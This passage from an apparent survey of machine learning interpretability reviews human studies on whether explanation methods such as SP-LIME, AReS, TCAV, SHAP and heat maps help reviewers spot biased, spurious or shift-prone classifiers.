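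If the classifier used only the two features in the example, SP-LIME would pick the review with the product code first, since that review adds 5.5 + 0.95 ≈ 6.4 and every other review adds 5.5. But real text classifiers use thousands of words, and ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 of them. A word with a weight of 0.3 outranks the code once it occurs in four reviews, because its importance is then √1.2 ≈ 1.1, compared with 0.95 for the code. The 63% guarantee applies to total importance, so a selection can satisfy it without showing the code.

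The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that SP-LIME takes a lot of computation because it needs a LIME explanation for every input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. A team could save time by running SP-LIME on a random sample, but a sample of 500 images has a 61% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one image in a thousand.

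### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether SP-LIME helps people recognise a classifier that will fail on new data. They trained two classifiers to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, the same newsgroup task as in FIND's experiment. One learned from the original posts and the other from a cleaned version, from which the researchers had manually removed many features that do not generalise. They also collected 819 web pages per class on the same subjects to measure how the classifiers would perform outside the newsgroups.

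| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the newsgroup scores would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw six documents, each with explanations for both classifiers side by side. Each explanation contained up to six words. The workers chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment compared LIME with a simpler explanation method, and SP-LIME's selection of documents with random selection, using 100 workers for each of the four combinations.

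*Why should I trust you?* gives the results only in a chart. According to a 2016 blog post with the same title, 89% of workers chose the better classifier with SP-LIME. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports 75% for LIME with random documents. Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations probably helped more than SP-LIME's selection of documents, although the 14 points that the selection added are over twice the standard error. The selection also helped in a second experiment, where workers marked words for removal from the worse classifier. They removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents, and the classifiers improved more with SP-LIME.

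This result is good evidence that people can catch some failures under distribution shift, but these failures were easy to spot. The original classifier relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A feature that common still shows up after averaging, and workers can see that it has nothing to do with religion without knowing any machine learning.

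The task was also easier than detection, because the workers knew they had to prefer one of two classifiers, whereas someone reviewing a single classifier has to decide whether anything is wrong. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment had no baseline without them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same dataset and still did not notice its serious problems. That suggests the explanations helped, though the earlier study had different participants and a different task.

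### Matching the outputs with other features

Researchers often judge a rule summary by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that a summary can have perfect fidelity and still conceal what the model uses. Their example has an acceptable feature, x₁, and a prohibited feature, x₂, which are always equal in the data. The model predicts 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the summary predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs are identical, but the summary leaves out the prohibited feature.

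Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for imperfect correlations. Let L(E, B) be the share of inputs on which the best possible summary E disagrees with the model B. Let ε_R be the share on which the best model without prohibited features disagrees with B. Finally, let ε_A be the extra error from keeping those features out of a summary of that restricted model. If

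L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊,

where ε₊ is the largest error the reviewer will accept, then a summary exists that looks acceptable and leaves the prohibited features out. Suppose the three quantities are 1%, 1% and 0.5%. The sum is 3.5%, so such a summary would satisfy a reviewer who asks for 95% fidelity.

They then tested such summaries on law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The students first said which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. They unanimously rejected race and gender, and most often wanted earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two facts the students most often wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The researchers also built three summaries of the model, which varied in whether they included these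 facts. In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model or one summary and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
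| Summary 3 | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance. The students also mainly cited whether race and gender appeared in the explanations as their reason. Warning them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect. The students judged soundly from what they saw, so training them to read more carefully would not have solved the problem.

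Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately created the misleading summaries by forbidding their algorithm to use race and gender, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary methods accidentally replace the features a model uses with correlated ones. Ordinary methods could do this because a fidelity score doesn't specifically reward a summary for using the model's own feature rather than a strongly correlated one. The experiment also had no fair model for comparison, so the students might have rejected any model whose summary mentioned race, even one that used it harmlessly.

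Fidelity is also an average, so it can hide a bias just as mean importance can. The third summary differed from the model on 1.8% of defendants. If all of them belonged to a group that made up 5% of defendants, the summary would differ from the model on 36% of that group.

One way to separate correlated features is to query the model on inputs in which they vary independently. Koriche and Bounia's method draws each feature separately, so in a version of the two-feature example with discrete values, x₁ would often be positive when x₂ was negative. The relevance of x₁ would drop to 0.5, while that of x₂ would be 1. But the method also scores the model on combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage.

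Another way is to let reviewers ask about the prohibited features directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students an interactive version of the summary tool, which could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was tiny, and the students had already named race and gender as features to leave out, so they knew what to ask about.

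### Summaries that display the subgroups

Rawal and Lakkaraju's tool AReS, presented in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), includes the comparison between groups in the explanation. It summarises recourse, meaning the changes a person would have to make to get a better decision. The outer rules name a subgroup and the inner rules list the changes. For example, a hypothetical summary of a loan model might show that women with low savings have to raise their savings and find a better-paid job, while men with low savings only have to raise their savings. A reviewer can see the difference by comparing two lines.

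AReS selects rules by a weighted score, which rewards rules that change the model's decision and cover many rejected people, and penalises changes that are difficult or large. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules and ten subgroups. Users can choose the features that define the subgroups, such as race. If they don't, the tool picks the subgroups, but in the experiments it used only conditions that held for at least 1% of people. A bias against a smaller group could therefore be left out before any rules were scored.

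Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. In the main user study, 21 participants saw either an AReS summary by racial subgroup or averages of individual recourses from a method called AR-LIME. They said whether the model was biased against a racial subgroup or chose "hard to determine". Those who said it was biased described the bias, and two evaluators judged the descriptions. Another 36 participants did the same for a neural network and a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

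| Model | Noticed the bias, AReS | Noticed it, AR-LIME | Described it correctly, AReS | Described it correctly, AR-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed rules | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

Unlike FIND's experiments, this study asked people whether the model had a bug and measured diagnosis separately from detection. When shown averages for the constructed model, 80% of participants answered "hard to determine", so they seem to have realised that they lacked information. By contrast, most of the law students who saw no mention of race had been willing to deploy the model.

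AReS had several advantages in the first comparison. The constructed model had the same form as an AReS summary, which presumably made it unusually easy to summarise. The researchers also set the subgroups to race, the feature named in the question, so participants did not have to identify the relevant feature themselves. On the logistic regression, AR-LIME did just as well at detection, possibly because its linear approximation suits a linear model. With only nine or ten people in each group, the smaller differences are very uncertain.

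The models described in the study were all biased, so the study could not measure how often reviewers report bias in an unbiased model. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in the summary can hide biases, especially against groups with little data, or suggest biases that do not exist. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings and investigating any apparent bias before acting on it.

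### Which cases the bias affects

Even a summary that includes race doesn't show which decisions depended on it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied this with 160 crowd workers and a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the version trained on the original data, being African American raised the predicted risk, with a weight of 0.177. In another version, trained on data processed to reduce the bias, the weight for race was −0.036. Changing only a defendant's race would have changed the original version's prediction for 23 people in the test data but not for 992 others.

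Each worker saw one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation. One global style showed the weight of every feature as a row of plus or minus signs, and the other showed the share of people in each category whose label matched the prediction. One local style showed which changes to the defendant's details would reverse the prediction, and the other showed how many similar people in the training data had the same label. For each of six defendants, workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the software had made the prediction fairly. Two of the six came from the group whose prediction depended on race.

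Workers rated the original model as less fair than the processed one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the rest. The gap between the two kinds of prediction was larger with local explanations. It differed significantly between the style that listed changes that would reverse the prediction and the style that showed feature weights (p = 0.02), while two other comparisons between local and global styles were borderline (p = 0.07). This makes sense, because the list of weights is the same for every defendant. To find the affected cases, a worker would have to add up the weights and notice that the total was close to the cutoff.

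The result also depended on the workers' opinions. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor for predicting crime, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. They may have seen what the others saw but not considered it a fault. Because a fairness rating combines detection with moral judgement, a low detection rate in such a study would not necessarily mean that the explanation failed to show the bias. Workers who already trusted machine learning also became more confident that the predictions were fair when they saw global explanations. Including a less biased model strengthens the design, since it shows that the workers were not simply giving everything low ratings.

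### Features that fail on other data

A summary of training data also cannot show which features will fail elsewhere. Suppose "atheists" had appeared in 22% of the newsgroup posts and pointed to atheism 99% of the time, just as "Posting" did. A score based only on the model and these posts could be the same for both words, although "atheists" is useful on web pages and "Posting" is not. The crowd workers in the word-removal experiment used general knowledge to tell such words apart. They had no access to the web pages and did not know the pages existed.

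General knowledge is less useful for a phrase like "my 3 year old", which makes sense in a positive review of children's shoes. The shop could compute the same summary separately for clothing and electronics reviews. Suppose "my … year old" occurs in 4% of clothing reviews and 3% of electronics reviews. Of the reviews containing the phrase, 90% are positive for clothing and 50% for electronics. A reviewer who saw these figures side by side would not have to imagine how the phrase might appear in a complaint about a laptop. However, the shop would need labelled electronics reviews, because unlabelled ones would show only that the phrase had become slightly rarer. It could use those same labels to measure the drop in accuracy directly, so the comparison would mainly help diagnose the cause.

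Koriche and Bounia's relevance score could provide a warning without labeled data, because it compares the model's outputs with each other and depends on how often each feature occurs. In the earlier example, a single word explained the classifier with a relevance of 0.99 when the product code occurred in 1% of inputs. If the code occurred in 30% of the new inputs, two inputs without the word would get the same output with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the relevance would fall to 0.79. The shop could tell from this drop that the old explanation no longer describes the model well, but not whether the new outputs were wrong.

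### Grouping and querying explanations

Some newer tools keep more of the local detail. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) group local explanations instead of averaging them all. They calculate how much each word contributes to a classifier's output on a text, keep the five highest scores, and cluster texts with similar high-scoring words. Texts affected by a shortcut can then form their own cluster, even if they are a minority.

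In a test with a planted bug, a pair of made-up words determined the label regardless of the rest of the sentence. The clustering put all 227 affected sentences, and no others, in one group. Ebert and colleagues clustered 2,500 real film reviews that the model had classified as negative. The main terms in one group were digits and a slash, because the reviews contained ratings such as "4/10". About 98% of the reviews in this group contained a rating, but the group included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words.

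The planted pair occurred in about 20% of the clustered sentences, and ratings in 10% of the clustered reviews, so these tests provide little evidence about very rare triggers. More encouragingly, Wikipedia comments beginning with "redirect talk:" formed a visible cluster, although they made up only slightly more than 1% of the test set. In all these cases, the evidence is the clusters' scores and the researchers' own reading of the clusters. It doesn't show whether other people would recognise a group of digits as a bug, and researchers who had read film reviews by hand already knew about the ratings.

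GLARE stores the local explanations in a database, so a rare pattern remains available no matter how little it contributes to an average. A language model translates the reviewer's question into a database query, using 24 templates for questions such as how often an object matters for a class, or which objects distinguish two classes. A reviewer who asks for the most common objects will still miss the rare ones, but can find an object that matters in only one image by asking about it specifically.

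Vasu and Mangannavar tested GLARE on 500 questions about a model that classifies scenes. The main version answered 95.2% correctly, compared with 74.4% for a system of hand-written text patterns. GLARE's score fell to 79.6% when the questions contained spelling mistakes. Without retraining, it scored 89.6% on a database with different objects and scenes. The researchers generated the questions from templates and checked the answers by computer, so the scores measure how accurately GLARE translates questions. None of the four parts of the evaluation had people use the interface to look for a bug.

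## Reviewers who know what to look for and reviewers who do not

In human studies from 2016, 2020 and 2022, people looked for bugs, often without being told what to look for. Nearly all the explanations they saw were local, usually heat maps for single images. The exception was TCAV, a method in the 2022 study that scores whole classes and so resembles a small global summary.

Some of the findings should apply to global summaries too. A person who sees a cue in a heat map or a word cloud has to decide whether a good model would use it, and that decision depends on what they expect and what else they can see, such as wrong labels. Other findings are specific to local explanations. A heat map can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if the reviewer opens an X-ray that has one, while a global summary collects cues from many inputs, so the reviewer doesn't have to choose which ones to open.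 The summary may still omit a rare tag, as in the product-code example. The results below are therefore not estimates of how well people would do with word clouds or rule lists.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why should I trust you?*, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

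The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and no explanations. Eight labels were correct, but a wolf without snow was labelled a husky and a husky in snow was labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which show the image regions that contributed most to the label, and answered again.

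| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot with diagnosis. Before seeing them, everyone who mentioned snow had other theories as well. But the snow was not really hidden, because the classifier's label matched the presence of snow in all ten photographs and the actual animal in only eight. A careful student could work out the fault from the two errors, and 17 of the 27 distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanations. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. The study also had no sound classifier with which to measure false alarms.

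*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reused the task with 242 participants but tested whether they could predict the classifier's output on new photographs. In each of three rounds, they studied five examples and then made predictions for seven others. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so a person who named the animal without understanding the fault would predict its output correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 80% on the photographs used in 2016. In one part of the study, uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output than they were with no explanation.

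### Five models for sale

Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger test in 2020 with several kinds of bug. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's label and a heat map, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They then chose one of four ready-made reasons for their rating or wrote their own. Each participant answered 21 different questions and one repeated question that checked their attention.

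Three methods produced the heat maps. The gradient method shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the model's score for a class. SmoothGrad averages these maps over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images.

There were five model conditions:

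- **Normal:** a model trained on ten breeds without any planted bug.
- **Spurious:** a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw it applied to images with these backgrounds.
- **Mislabelled:** a model trained on entirely random labels.
- **Re-initialised:** a normal model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights.
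- **Out of distribution:** the normal model, applied to breeds that were not in its training data.

For the first three conditions, Adebayo and colleagues give these median ratings, with means in brackets where they report them:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Mislabelled | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

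One mean and median in the last row cannot both be right. If the median is 2, at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean must be at least 1.5. Perhaps the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were swapped, but participants rejected the mislabelled model in either case.

Participants also firmly rejected the re-initialised model and the model on unfamiliar breeds. The type of heat map made no significant difference in either case (p = 0.085 and p = 0.109). That fits the reasons they gave, which were mostly about wrong labels and rarely about the heat maps.

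Participants were divided on the spurious model. With each type of heat map, most said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. A person may notice that the heat map is odd and still recommend a model whose labels look right. With Integrated Gradients, the spurious model got a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one, so those heat maps gave participants no usable warning.

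Adebayo and colleagues also measured the heat maps themselves, using a separate classifier of birds and dogs. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the planted backgrounds, the maps from 15 methods had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to a reference map of the background, so the sign of the bug was there to see. For mislabelled training images, they compared maps from a model that had learned the wrong label with maps from one that had learned the right label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, which means that the maps would hardly help anyone find the mislabelled images. Participants were thus least decisive about the bug that the maps showed best, and they firmly rejected a mislabelled model although maps reveal little about wrong labels. (The comparison is loose, because only 10% of the labels were wrong in the bird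 and dog classifier.)

The study had no condition without heat maps, so it cannot show how much the gradient and SmoothGrad maps contributed to the low ratings of the spurious model. The question about reasons may also understate the maps' role, because a participant who noticed both a wrong label and a strange heat map could choose only one preset answer, and the wrong label is the more obvious choice.

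### When distribution shift is easy to see

The survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treats shift as the less obvious kind of bug, but here people rejected it more firmly than a spurious correlation. This is because the quality testers saw the new data and the classifier's outputs, neither of which FIND's workers saw. The model could only output one of its ten breeds, so every label for an unfamiliar breed was wrong.

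The model with the spurious correlation would have been easier to reject on other images. Sand dunes were the background for Newfoundlands in its training data. If the researchers had shown it a pug on sand dunes, it might well have labelled the pug a Newfoundland, and participants could have rejected the model because the label was wrong. The fault would have been the same, so how subtle it seemed depended on the test images as well as on the type of bug.

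Some shifts are less obvious. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when a company starts using it on new data. One screen of four random outputs is far too few to tell these accuracies apart, because a reviewer will see no errors 66% of the time on the old data (0.9⁴) and 41% of the time on the new data (0.8⁴).

Reviewers also need to know the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues picked dog breeds they knew and gave participants a short guide to them. They acknowledge that people might not rely on the labels in an unfamiliar task. Someone without medical training can see that a pug is not a Newfoundland, but probably cannot tell whether a model has correctly judged the age of a hand from an X-ray.

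### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to sort hand X-rays into five age categories, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and images of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. The researchers used the spurious score described earlier to confirm which models relied on a signal.

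Their measures compare explanations from a spurious model f_s and a normal model f_n. Let x be an ordinary input and x⁺ the same input with the signal added. E(f, x) is the explanation for model f on input x, G is an ideal explanation that marks only the signal, and S measures similarity.

- **Known signal detection** is S(E(f_s, x⁺), G). A high value means that the explanation marks the signal when it is present.
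- **Cause for concern** is S(E(f_s, x), E(f_n, x)). A high value means that a reviewer who sees only ordinary inputs is unlikely to notice anything wrong.
- **False alarm** is S(E(f_n, x⁺), E(f_s, x⁺)). A high value means that a normal model looks as if it relies on the signal.

For heat maps, S is again the structural similarity index. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad had these results on the dog breeds:

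| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag well but hardly highlighted the blur, even on images that contained it. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. The similarity between the normal model's maps and the ideal explanation of a spurious model was 0.73, so a reviewer who sees a highlighted tag cannot conclude that the model depends on it.

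The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A value of 0.41 means the two models' maps differed quite a lot on ordinary images. This difference may not help detection, because maps from two normal models may also differ if the models started training from different random weights. A reviewer normally has only one model and would not know whether its maps were unusual. The score needs a reference value, such as the similarity between two normal models.

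TCAV avoids some of these problems because it tests named concepts. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method estimates how sensitive a class score is to that concept in the model's internal representation. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist or the radius, the scores for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. A global concept list can therefore look normal just because nobody put the spurious concept on it.

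Finding concepts automatically helped little. ACE cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The study's third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given image. If the model relies on a spurious tag and a reviewer picks an X-ray with that tag, more of the top-ranked training images will have it too. The reviewer still has to pick such an X-ray and notice what the images have in common.

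### Warned and unwarned reviewers

To test what people make of these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. (They do not report the size of each group.) Participants rated models on the same five-point scale as in 2020. This time there was a baseline condition with predictions only. The median ratings were:

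| Explanation | Normal, unwarned | Spurious, unwarned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for unwarned participants, and that only TCAV worked for warned ones, and only when the signal was visible. This is correct if "worked" means that people rejected the spurious model. That model's median rating did not fall below 3, the middle of the scale, in any unwarned condition.

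The medians can also be read as more favorable to explanations and less favorable to warnings. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. So the explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough for participants to reject the model. The warning did not widen this gap. With TCAV, warned participants rated both models one point lower, perhaps because they had become stricter without getting better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Separate rates of detection and false alarms for each group would be much more informative.

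Compared with predictions alone, influential training images lowered unwarned reviewers' rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but they did the same to the normal model. Without the normal model for comparison, this drop could be mistaken for partial detection. Explanations can also raise ratings regardless of their content. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that when people judged whether texts were deceptive, highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in the machine's predictions. Adding a condition with random explanations would help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

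Prior knowledge probably matters most when it tells people what to test. A reviewer warned about hospital tags can add them to TCAV's list of concepts or open an X-ray that has one, whereas the participants in this study judged material the researchers had prepared. FIND's workers on the bias tasks were also closer to the warned group, because they were given a hint about gender terms.

### Information that people may not see

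The unwarned participants failed to reject spurious models, but the explanations may still have contained useful information. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, measured how much information explanations contain by replacing the reviewer with a trained classifier, a simple kind of simulated user.

They used two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a small square, a stripe or random noise to images of one class. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones from different random starts. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to detect whether an explanation came from a spurious model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

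The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious and clean models. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Since real classifiers were usually not good enough for this equation to hold, Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

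| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

(Each range covers the three signals.)

All the scores are above 0.5. More surprisingly, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on 3dshapes heat maps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

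They also criticise the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise had a cause-for-concern score of 0.996, compared with 0.991 for ideal heat maps. The Explainer Divergence Scores differed much more clearly, at 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal maps. This supports the case for reference values, though the problem may be worse for simple shapes than for X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues measured almost no similarity between random images in their own setting.

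The two studies are compatible because the classifier had training that no human participant had. It learned from labelled explanations of 140 models with the same task and the same planted signal. Nobody had to describe the signal to it, but these examples gave it thorough evidence of how the signal changes an explanation, far more than the warned participants had.

Suppose every spurious model produces heat maps that are 2% brighter in one corner. A classifier trained on enough labelled examples could identify these models every time, but a person would probably not see the difference, and someone who did would have no reason to connect it with a bug. Cardozo and colleagues report no test with people, so their view that the information is often imperceptible is a judgement based on looking at the maps.

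A tool could in principle use such a classifier to warn the reviewer. But training it as Cardozo and colleagues did would require many models that rely on the signal and many that do not, and a team could hardly produce those unless it already suspected the signal.

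## How practitioners use global plots, model internals and error groups

Most participants in the studies above judged material that researchers had picked for them, but data scientists at work choose which plots to open, run their own checks and decide when to stop looking. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists from one large technology company examine a model built on data with planted faults.

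### Faults in plain sight

Each participant received a notebook with a dataset, a trained model and an explanation tool. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalised additive model, whose feature plots show the model itself. The other five had a model made of many decision trees and the SHAP tool. SHAP divides each prediction into scores for the input features and combines the scores from many predictions into a global chart. Both tools also explained individual predictions.

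Kaur and colleagues planted four faults in the data:

| Fault | How they planted it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included level of education as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
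| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |

That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, or 25%, even though the scoring was generous. The researchers asked about each affected feature by name, for example the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

The missing-values fault was clearly visible in the plots. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people, including 2,400 high earners, and someone changes the age of 240 high earners to 38. If 250 people really are 38 and 80 of them are high earners, the share of high earners at that age jumps from 32% to about 65%, while the shares at 37 and 39 hardly change. A model trained on these data learns the jump, so its plot for age spikes at 38.

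One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another tested the data for a difference in means, found that the result agreed with the SHAP chart, and reported the highest possible confidence. But that test could not have exposed the fault, because it used the same altered ages the model had learned from. Kaur and colleagues write that "some" participants explained suspicious patterns away, but don't give a number.

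Participants did much better on a question about distribution shift. When asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data after adjusting for inflation, 10 of the 11 saw a problem. But they could learn of the change from the question, and anyone who knows that jobs and wages have changed since 1994 could answer it without looking at a plot.

### Why the charts inspired trust

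The 11 participants rated their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One said that a tool that visualised the model was "very transparent, and that makes me trust it more". Only two participants made little use of their tool, because its explanations were less clear than they had expected.

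Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Each respondent saw charts from one tool. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. If people trust a tool simply because it shows them a chart, they should trust the rearranged charts as much as the real ones.

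People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the charts' content did affect their judgment. However, they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and they were no more likely to express suspicion in their written answers. Across all groups, 18.3% of respondents gave the model a low rating for deployment, 14.2% were neutral, and about two-thirds considered it ready to some degree.

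Only 1.9% of respondents accurately described the score axis of the global charts, and 48% misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Respondents could still give plausible reasons for what they saw. One approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, looking at a rearranged chart, found it sensible that a married, college-educated white man or woman with a full-time job would earn a lot. Such reasons are easy to produce for almost any feature related to income, so a plausible one is weak evidence that the model is sound.

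The survey doesn't show how much trust the charts added, because every respondent saw charts. Respondents also could not explore the data themselves. Many based their deployment ratings on performance figures and their experience with similar models.

### When people can see the whole model

Misread charts cannot explain every case of misplaced trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model simple enough to calculate by hand. It estimated the price of apartments in New York City as

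price = a + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet,

where a is a constant. These coefficients are a complete global explanation, since they leave out nothing about how the model works. A second version used six more features, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction.

The participants were crowd workers, not practitioners. The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups. Four had a model and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions, and the fifth had no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it.

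The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's predicted price was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom, although hardly anybody would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. People who saw the model's coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated prediction than people who saw the prediction without them (p = 0.003). Both groups gave higher estimates than people without a model, so the prediction raised estimates even when the coefficients were hidden.

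Three further experiments help narrow down the cause:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the coefficients make correction harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before they learned of the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
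| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that people who understood the formula could predict its inflated price, which may then have anchored their own estimate. The second is information overload, meaning that the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, the effect persisted when nobody had to predict the formula's price, which suggests that anchoring on this prediction was not the only cause. The effect of the warning fits the overload explanation.

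But two coefficients are not much information. Seeing the calculation might also make a high price look justified, because it shows exactly where the extra $700,000 comes from. A warning would weaken that impression too, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Some people may also have lowered their estimates simply because the message asked them to take the unusual configuration into account.

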